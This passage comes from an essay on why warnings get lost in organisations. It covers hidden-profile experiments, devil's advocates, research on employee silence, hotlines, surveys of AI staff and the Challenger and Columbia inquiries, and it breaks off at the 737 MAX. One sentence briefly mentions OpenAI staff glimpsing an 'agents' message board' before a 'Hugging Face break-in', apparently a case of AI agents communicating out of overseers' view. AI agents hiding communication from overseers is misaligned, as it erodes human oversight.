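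Discussion may not be enough to show a group that B is the better option. Suppose three reviewers all know the same three points for A, and each knows two points for B that the others don't. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but a fact that only one knows will come up just 40% of the time. After the discussion, each reviewer will know three points for A and an average of 3.6 for B (their own two and 1.6 of their colleagues' four), which puts B slightly ahead. But people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If the reviewers mention each of B's advantages only 20% of the time, the average for B falls to 2.8 and A still looks better.

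Garold Stasser and William Titus tested the idea in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information into a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. Some of these groups began with their members split between the two weaker candidates, but this disagreement did not help them.

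In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. They also talked far more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member had. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference, so moving a review to a chat channel is unlikely to fix the problem.

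OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff had seen some of the agents' message board, but what they saw did not reach the leaders who needed to know. The students left facts out even though being in one room made sharing easier. Leaders can make this worse. Esser describes three experiments in which each member had some information nobody else had. In two of them, groups with a domineering leader brought up fewer facts.

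Disagreement can help a group find the missing facts. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates, again with a hidden profile. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that started out divided did significantly better, even when no member preferred the right candidate, and better still when one did. It did not matter whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

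The researchers attribute this result to divided groups discussing the candidates more intensively and bringing out more of the relevant information. The result fits Asch's finding that a mistaken dissenter can free other people to be right, but it conflicts with the 1985 experiment, in which a split between two weaker candidates did not help. The two experiments differed in several ways, including group size, so the later result does not mean that any disagreement is enough to improve a decision.

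### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A manager who wants disagreement might appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a proposal whatever they privately think of it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which the critic also argues for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

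In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who were appointed to disagree. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. A sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of these versions did. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of further reasons for the view they already held.

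These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic. An appointed critic may be easier to ignore than a sincere dissenter, who might be right and will probably keep objecting, because everyone knows the appointed critic is playing a part and will stop when the exercise ends. But a sincere dissenter takes a personal risk that an appointed critic does not. Some institutions have permanent units of appointed critics, whose members have more time and authority than a student given the role for an hour.

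Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked on a business decision in groups of three. Groups tend to ask for further information that supports the option they already favour. Having a member who really disagreed from the start reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

Managers cannot order sincere disagreement, but they can avoid suppressing it. A manager can collect written opinions before the meeting, then ask someone who already has a doubt to speak first, so that the appointed critic is sincere. Collecting opinions beforehand also guards against cascades.

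### From student groups to a technical company

Most of these experiments used students who had never met and had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. An engineer at an AI developer works with the same colleagues every day, has a manager who affects her pay, and may own shares in the company. This could make her conform more than Asch's subjects did. But she also has years of training and a professional reputation, and she can often run another test instead of relying on her impression.

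The majority in Asch's experiments was also lying. When ten competent colleagues at a company disagree with an engineer, their disagreement is evidence that she has made a mistake, and she may be sensible to give in. Asch's results show that people can yield even when they have good reason not to, but the experiments cannot show how much of the agreement in a real review is unreasonable.

Hidden-profile experiments have a similar limitation. Researchers design the task so that the option members prefer at first is wrong, so the experiments can't show how often dissent turns a group away from a right choice. Suppose dissent raises a group's chance of choosing correctly from 10% to 40% when its first preference is wrong, but lowers it from 95% to 90% when its first preference is right. If the first preference is wrong in one case out of five, dissent raises the group's overall success rate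 by 2 percentage points (6 gained and 4 lost). If it is wrong in one case out of ten, dissent lowers the rate by 1.5 points (3 gained and 4.5 lost). These figures are invented, and the laboratory studies give little idea of the real ones. Dissent could still be worth having in the second case if releasing a dangerous model does much more harm than delaying a safe one.

Readers should not assume the effects would be the same size in a company, but their direction may be more reliable, especially where different methods agree. Laboratory studies are controlled but not very realistic. Historical cases involve high-stakes decisions, though researchers interpret them with hindsight. Both suggest that leaders harm decisions by announcing their preference and that a methodical procedure helps. The evidence that sincere dissent helps comes mostly from experiments, not all of them on students.

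The greatest difference between the experiments and a developer's decisions is that the researchers knew the right answer. A developer can sometimes find it. If the engineer's team disagrees about whether one attempt per question is enough, it can rerun the test with a hundred. But nobody can check in advance whether a new model will behave well after a year of use by millions of people. For such questions, the experiments support the claim that a dissenter will get more facts and options discussed, but they cannot show that the decision will be right more often.

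## Why do employees keep doubts to themselves, and do reporting systems help?

When employees explain why they kept a doubt to themselves, most of their reasons are either fear of the consequences, such as losing their job or their colleagues' good opinion, or a belief that speaking up would change nothing.

A ban on retaliation addresses employees' fear of punishment, but not their doubt that objecting will change anything. As a rough example, suppose the engineer who doubts the biological weapons test values a rerun at 100 points. She thinks an objection has a 5% chance of getting one, and expects to lose 10 points through strained relations and harm to her career. Her expected gain is only 5 points, so she says nothing. If the company convinces her that nobody will punish her, the expected loss might fall to 6 points, because she would still spend time on the objection and annoy the colleague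 who ran the test. That is still more than she expects to gain, so she stays silent. But if managers had answered earlier objections well enough for her to put her chances at 20%, her expected gain would be 20 points, and she would object even if she still expected to lose 10.

Protection matters more to employees who fear losing their jobs even if their argument persuades people than to those who keep quiet for other reasons. A company that wants to hear from both groups has to make speaking up safer and also give better answers to the doubts people raise.

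### What employees say about their own silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise something important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not. The rest said they could speak up only to certain people or about certain subjects.

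Interviewees most often avoided discussing the performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with how the organisation worked, at 35%. The engineer's objection involves both, since she is criticising a colleague's test and the plan he followed. One man at a non-profit said that "when there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything" to the project directors. Some interviewees could discuss a particular task but not wider concerns. An engineer in their position might question the number of attempts in one test but not the company's whole approach to testing.

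The most common reason for silence was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker, and so damaging relationships at work. Futility was the third most common, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, which quotes an employee who thought a comment was "unlikely to change anything". Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, came just behind. A company can forbid managers to fire engineers for raising doubts, but this doesn't remove the more common fear that colleagues will think less of them.

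The 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts people who withheld at least one concern, so someone who had raised fifty problems and withheld one would be among the 34. The researchers also recruited from part-time management classes at one university and told students what the study was about, which may have attracted those with relevant experiences to report.

Later research used larger samples and more methods. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, they found that people who feel less powerful than others at work are more likely to withhold concerns. These people could be staying silent because they are afraid or because they think speaking up is futile, and the finding does not show which matters more.

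Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan addressed that question more directly in 2021 by combining earlier studies with new survey data. They found that speaking up was more closely linked to believing one can make a difference, while withholding concerns was more closely linked to feeling unsafe. This makes sense if speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. An engineer can raise five small problems in a week because her manager usually fixes them, and still keep quiet about a sixth that might embarrass him. On this evidence, protection from retaliation is worth having, even though it doesn't address the belief that speaking up won't change anything.

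Morrison's 2023 review of the previous decade's research on employee voice also treats speaking and silence as related but separate. It describes a large body of work linking managers' openness to how much their staff tell them. Many of these studies use questionnaires, so it is often hard to tell whether open managers encourage staff to speak or whether staff who speak freely come to see their managers as open.

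### Beliefs that nobody tests

Some people never weigh the costs and benefits at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. People took these beliefs for granted, and held back even suggestions meant to help the company. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists five such beliefs, which in plain terms are roughly these:

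- The boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, because he probably had a hand in it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for one's career.

The belief that people need solid data before speaking up would be enough to keep the engineer quiet. She suspects that extra attempts would raise the model's score, but she can only get the data by running the test she wants to ask for.

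These beliefs can survive in a workplace where speaking up is safe, because someone who never contradicts her manager never finds out how he would react. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, traces them to people's past dealings with authority. If that is right, employees at a new company with tolerant managers can still stay silent because they learned caution at school or in earlier jobs. Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual remedies assume people deliberately weigh the risks of speaking against the chance of success. A policy document may do little for someone who stays silent without weighing them, and seeing a colleague contradict the boss and get a civil answer would probably help more.

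But these beliefs are sometimes right. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Ethan Burris, 2012) reports one field study and two experiments comparing employees who challenged existing practices with employees who spoke in support of them. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers, were less willing to back their ideas, and saw them as less loyal and more threatening.

A manager can impose this sort of penalty without meaning to. If the manager comes to think of the engineer as difficult and gives her a slightly worse performance review as a result, someone investigating retaliation would find no order or motive, and the manager might not even be aware of having penalized her. The engineer could reduce the risk by presenting her objection as support for the company's aims, for example by saying that extra attempts would help the result stand up to outside review. But if she puts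 it too gently, the manager may take it for a minor improvement that can wait until after the release.

### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

A shortage of reported problems can be a bad sign. Amy Edmondson, Detert's co-author, saw this in the 1990s when she studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, though she had expected them to have fewer errors. The rates varied about tenfold between units.

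Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates observed the units and interviewed staff, and the units he judged most open tended to have the most detected errors. Errors stayed hidden in units where nurses feared blame.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had made. The better teams may have made more mistakes as well as reporting more. But the study shows why an executive cannot assume that the number of reported problems is the actual number.

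Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson later surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. People in lower-status jobs generally felt less safe speaking up, but status mattered less in units whose leaders invited and valued contributions from staff. At an AI developer, a junior tester might likewise see more risk in using a reporting channel than a well-known researcher would.

### What a busy hotline tells a company

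The largest study of formal reporting systems, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), used records from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. It covered nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

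Stubben and Welch estimate that each standard deviation increase in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years. If report volumes followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average would get more reports than about five in six companies.

The study shows only a correlation between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits, which could have several explanations. The most obvious is that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. Well-run companies may also both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Or a company that expects to be sued may discourage staff from putting complaints in writing, so the threat of lawsuits would reduce the number of reports. Stubben and Welch could adjust for differences they could measure, such as company size, but not for everything that makes a company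 well run. A stronger test would introduce better channels at some companies or offices before others, in random order, and compare what happened.

Even a causal link would be little evidence about technical dissent, because hotlines mainly receive reports of misconduct, which often leads to lawsuits. A technical concern, such as a test allowing one attempt per question, is unlikely to lead to one.

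AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. This is weaker evidence, because EQS sells reporting systems and companies cannot count damage they have never discovered.

The more useful lesson from Stubben and Welch is that a quiet hotline doesn't necessarily mean a company has few problems. If staff at one company notice 20 serious flaws in a year and report 80% of them, while staff at another notice 60 and report 10%, the first company receives 16 reports and the second receives six. Management at the second company has not heard about 54 flaws that staff noticed, compared with four at the first, even though the second looks cleaner.

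A company could estimate what share of flaws its staff report by having auditors look for flaws independently. If auditors find 30 flaws and staff had already reported six of them, the reporting rate is about 20%. If staff had reported 40 flaws in total, the true total would be around 200 (40/0.2). The method assumes that auditors are just as likely to find a flaw that staff reported as one they didn't. It also misses any flaw that neither staff nor auditors can see, so a shared blind spot would make the estimated total too low.

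AIWI wants developers to publish the number of reports, their outcomes, the share made anonymously, how satisfied the people who made them were with the result, and how many of those people later left. A rising share of anonymous reports could mean that staff have become more frightened, or that people who used to say nothing have begun to use the hotline.

### What surveys of AI staff show

In a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*), and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

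The figure is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of the leading developers, and the result depends heavily on who chose to answer. If people who had kept quiet were four times as likely to take part as everyone else, a true figure of 53% would appear as 82%. The question also covered only silence due to professional risk, so the figure does not measure how many people kept quiet because they thought nobody would listen.

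The 82% is also close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among employees of ordinary companies more than twenty years earlier. The two studies used different questions, so the similar figures don't show that the rates are the same, but they are a reason to doubt that AI staff are unusually silent. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that a third of more than 1,000 Americans would not report misconduct because they feared the consequences. The survey covered misconduct rather than technical doubts, and the law firm that commissioned it has a whistleblower practice.

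AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at the leading developers and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey wrote of the company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which resembles the penalty Burris measured. A former insider claimed that managers would automatically learn who had attended training on the reporting system.

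AIWI doesn't say how many people took part in this research, and a group that supports whistleblowers probably hears more from staff who distrust their employers. So these accounts show that such distrust exists at the developers but not how common it is.

In 2026 AIWI was running a more careful survey, open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. Coventry University helped develop it, and its ethics board approved the questions. They cover what staff know about the concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI promises to publish a report, but no results appear to have been published.

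The design of AIWI's survey reflects how hard it is to study frightened employees. Every question is optional, including the one about who the respondent works for. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that help confirm where people work and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious engineer might notice the contradiction and leave, and the results would then miss the kind of person AIWI wants to hear from.

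Interviews by Alessia Vlasceanu, a researcher at the University of Manchester, show futility more clearly. She spoke to AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), they could readily name risks in their systems and safeguards they would like to add, but lacked the authority to add them. They also described deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed, and said that raising concerns hurt them professionally.

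Vlasceanu concludes that engineers do not lack awareness and that more intensive training would make no difference. Her interviews support this for the risks the engineers named, but cannot rule out blind spots the engineers share.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that employees may tell an external reviewer about failures they had kept from senior managers. But they also list self-censorship among the problems such reviews face. If an engineer knows that her manager will read the reviewer's findings and can guess who supplied them, she has much the same reasons to stay silent as she did before.

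### Why speaking may cost more at an AI developer

**Unvested equity.** Staff at AI developers often receive part of their pay as shares that become theirs only if they stay. Transformer argues that this keeps OpenAI staff quiet, because most have no job security and could lose large future payouts if the company fired them. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. His case shows how much money can be involved, although he had already earned that equity. The only measurement comes from the Movchan survey, in which 40% gave fear of losing equity as a reason for keeping quiet, but people do not always know their own reasons. A better test would compare how often people object just before and just after a large block of shares becomes theirs.

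Owning shares could also encourage employees to speak up, since an accident might make the shares worthless. But an engineer who lost her job for speaking up would bear that loss alone, while everyone who owned shares would benefit if she prevented an accident.

**A small job market.** Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher with a reputation for causing trouble might struggle to find similar work. Fear of blacklisting was the most common reason in the Movchan survey, but the survey did not measure whether companies actually blacklist anyone. Well-known whistleblowers have had mixed outcomes. AIWI followed six named people from AI and large technology companies. Three had founded organisations, and one still worked for the company he had criticised. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after raising safety concerns at Tesla but remained unemployed. These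 cases are weak evidence of what happens to an engineer whose objection never becomes public. She may also have some protection because she is hard to replace.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that because almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, the case itself serves as a warning to everyone still at the company. This is plausible, but they infer the effect on colleagues rather than measure it, and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

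**Secrecy between teams.** Developers keep some work secret even from their own staff, to protect trade secrets and prevent leaks. An engineer who has seen only part of a project may assume that somebody with fuller access has already dealt with her concern. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people with access to many secrets stop learning from people without it, because they keep wondering what those people would say if they knew the secrets too. An executive at an AI developer could dismiss an engineer's sound objection for the same reason. But this is an analogy with government, and no study has measured the effect at an AI company.

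Efforts to trace leaks may add to employees' caution. AIWI, drawing on press reports, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to identify who had access to leaked information by comparing news stories with internal messages, emails and documents. Although the tool was meant to find leakers rather than critics, an engineer who knew about it might hesitate to write down a doubt that could later appear in a newspaper.

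**Belief in the mission.** Many people join these companies because they think advanced AI is coming anyway and that their employer will handle it better than its rivals. Such a person may keep quiet because delaying a release would help a competitor she trusts less, or because she wants to save her influence for a more important dispute. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, called this the "effectiveness" trap in a 1968 article about Vietnam. Officials who doubted the war stayed silent to preserve their influence for the next dispute, then stayed silent in that one for the same reason. A former OpenAI employee, who claimed to have been fairly outspoken there, has described often holding back things that seemed true and important for fear of losing credibility.

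That is one person's account, and nobody has measured how common the habit is. Belief in the mission could just as well make people speak up, as Hirschman thought loyalty did, because they care whether the company gets things right. The effect may depend on whether the engineer expects a better moment to speak later. If she is waiting for one, a promise not to punish her would change little. She would have less reason to wait if every reviewer had to state their largest remaining doubt on a fixed date before each release.

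## What part did lost warnings play in Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX?

Engineers raised concerns before NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. Official inquiries found that in each case some of these concerns never reached someone who might have acted on them. The inquiries also found mistakes that engineers and managers had made together, which a better dissent channel might not have corrected. Because each inquiry followed a disaster, the inquiries can show how a warning got lost but not how often such warnings are right.

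### Challenger: the night before the launch

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second meant as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the launch decision from testimony and documents.

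Rubber hardens in the cold and fills a gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

| Eastern time | What happened |
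|---|---|
| 27 January, 2.30 pm | Thiokol's engineers in Utah meet to discuss the forecast |
| 5.45 pm | In a first call, Thiokol tells NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which manages the boosters, that it favours a delay |
| 8.45 pm | In a second call, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommends against launching below 53°F |
| 10.30 pm | Thiokol's staff leave the call to confer for five minutes and take about 30 |
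| 11 pm | Thiokol's managers return and recommend launching |
| 11.30 pm | Two Marshall managers phone the head of the shuttle programme about other matters and do not mention the O-rings |
| 28 January, 9 am | Senior managers discuss ice on the launch pad, apparently without discussing the O-rings |

Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's first recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by it, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that a 53°F limit might prevent them from launching until April. Their technical argument was that hot gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern when asked, and said he had been trying to get the data since October.

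While Thiokol's staff conferred, Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers made the decision without the engineers.

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that the joint would fail, because the boosters had survived every earlier flight. Thiokol's managers admitted that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching anyway.

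The warning went no further than Marshall. When the call resumed, Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. People outside Utah could easily have thought the engineers had changed their minds. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay. They told him it was not his concern, then phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about ice and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not about the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring question settled and a matter for his own level of management.

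Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have refused to launch if he had known. He said this after the disaster, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done, but the warning was lost either way because it never reached him.

### The comparison nobody made

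Thiokol's engineers could have made a stronger argument than they did. When people discussed temperature that night, they compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that O-rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

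If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission knew the results when it chose where to divide the flights. Still, the comparison needed no new tests and would have been a good reply to the point about the launch at 75°F.

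According to the commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis, so the case also involves something close to a shared blind spot. The engineers suspected that cold was dangerous, but they missed the best evidence for it in their own records. If someone had passed their objection to Aldrich, he would have received Boisjoly's photographs and a worry that Boisjoly could not quantify. That might have been enough to delay the launch, but Aldrich would have had to trust the engineers' judgement.

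### Groupthink or normalised deviance?

Groupthink was the standard explanation of the launch decision for ten years, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Social scientists found several of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. NASA had never lost anyone in flight and was overconfident, and the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm, which made them easier to stereotype. The silence when Reinartz asked for objections looks like self-censorship, and he and Mulloy acted much like mindguards when they kept the dispute from Aldrich.

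But the people on the call worked for different organisations at three sites and argued for about two hours, so they were not much like a close-knit group that avoids disagreement.

In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People find that a machine is not behaving as its designers expected, study the problem, decide it is tolerable and carry on. Each time nothing terrible happens, the problem looks more normal. In her account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding a doubt.

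Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalled that she had expected to write about misconduct, but after 13 months she found that the supposed rule violations she was studying complied with NASA's rules. For example, the commission was angry that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review before launch and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception after that review.

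The history of the O-rings fits her theory well. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. By 1984 Marshall was accepting a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another of the booster's joints lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup held. Mulloy then imposed the launch constraint, but waived it for every later flight up to Challenger.

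Even a safety check contributed to the problem. Before each flight, technicians pumped gas into the joints to make sure the rings would seal. The pressure could blow holes in the protective putty, and these holes later let hot gas through to the rings. When NASA raised the test pressure for one type of joint, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88% after a further increase. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the side effect but accepted it because they thought a weaker test might miss a bad seal.

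Mulloy pointed out on the eve of the launch that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 38% of the time.

Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the drift. First, tight budgets and a crowded schedule made safety compromises seem an ordinary part of engineering, to engineers as well as managers. The second reason is what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody means to hide it. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review were cut to ten minutes at the top. In February 1985 Thiokol's 18-page analysis, which mentioned the effect of cold, was reduced to a single page that omitted it. Five days before Challenger's launch,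 NASA staff mistakenly recorded the O-ring problem as closed, so it dropped out of the final review.

Vaughan is right that the engineers shared in the earlier decisions. Those who opposed the launch had helped to write the assessments that called the damage acceptable, and Boisjoly told the commission he had been comfortable flying at the temperatures of earlier flights. Vaughan also found that the commission called as witnesses seven working engineers who had opposed the launch and none who had favoured it, so the public hearings made the engineers look more united than they were.

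Vaughan sometimes makes the engineers sound too content. Boisjoly warned Lund in July 1985 of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that catastrophe was an official NASA category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not bureaucratic language. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, had come to believe that the company should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the joint. When asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

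Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, similarly accused her of treating the launch as routine business that administrators merely carried out. The criticism is partly fair for the night before the launch. Reinartz told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, and he could have decided otherwise.

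The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem was groupthink, NASA needed to run the meeting differently. Hardy and Mulloy could have withheld their opinions until the engineers had finished, and Reinartz could have asked each engineer by name for a recommendation. On 27 January that would probably have brought out Boisjoly's and Thompson's objections. But the same poll in 1984 might well have produced a sincere vote to keep flying, because most of the engineers seem to have thought the damage was tolerable.

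If the problem was normalised deviance, NASA needed to keep its standards from loosening. It could have set a limit on O-ring damage in advance and grounded the shuttle when a flight exceeded it. It could also have asked people who had not approved the earlier flights to review the whole record, including the flights without damage. These measures do not depend on anyone being worried or brave enough to object. They would have done little to help Boisjoly the night before the launch, when he was already worried and had said so.

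Vaughan's theory seems to explain the years before the launch better, and the commission's account of a lost warning fits the night before it, so NASA needed both kinds of remedy. Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that NASA changed its procedures, allowed engineers into every level of review and moved or retired the managers responsible. But NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority over all safety staff that the commission had called for, and budget pressure returned.

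### Columbia: the pictures nobody took

Seventeen years after Challenger, foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle spent 16 days in space with a hole in the wing's heat shield, then broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the official report, notes that the shuttle's early designers were extremely worried about falling foam, since a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield. But foam fell off on many flights and the shuttles kept returning, so managers came to see the damage as something to repair after landing. Vaughan saw the same pattern here as with the O-rings. She worked on the board's staff, so its agreement with her is not independent support for her theory.

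Engineers reviewing the launch films noticed the strike on the second day of the flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, but the films did not show whether it had done any damage. NASA could have asked the US military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the board found that staff tried three times to arrange this. One attempt came from the group that had spotted the strike, another from a contractor's manager, and the third from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers assigned to estimate the damage. Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team for NASA, emailed an engineering manager to ask whether they could "beg" for outside help.

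On 22 January the Defense Department began to act on one of these requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, heard about it and asked several colleagues whether anyone needed the pictures. They knew of no one who did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request, and the warning went no further. Ham was looking for an official requirement, while the people who wanted the pictures had asked through a different chain of managers.

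The engineers came to believe that they would get the pictures only if they could show a mandatory need for them. That meant proving that the wing was probably damaged, which they could hardly do without the pictures. The board concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal after Challenger.

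Rocha then wrote a much blunter email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, and later said he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads. The request for pictures was a lost warning, but this email, the strongest statement of his concern, remained an unspoken doubt because no decision-maker received it. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, an article on Space.com, says the board counted eight missed opportunities during the flight. In one of them, nobody answered an earlier email from Rocha asking whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing.

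The engineers' own analysis also made it easier for managers to relax. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was based on. They reported that the shuttle could probably land safely, but stressed how uncertain this was. The manager who summarised the work for Ham's team passed on the conclusion but little of the uncertainty, and did not say in the summary that the engineers still wanted pictures.

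Some managers also doubted that anyone could do anything about a damaged wing. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome. He also said that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from a government mapping agency. In its final report, the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible if NASA had found the hole early enough. Managers who assumed that a rescue was impossible had little reason to look for the damage that would have given NASA a reason to plan one.

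### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a sensor gave a false reading of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

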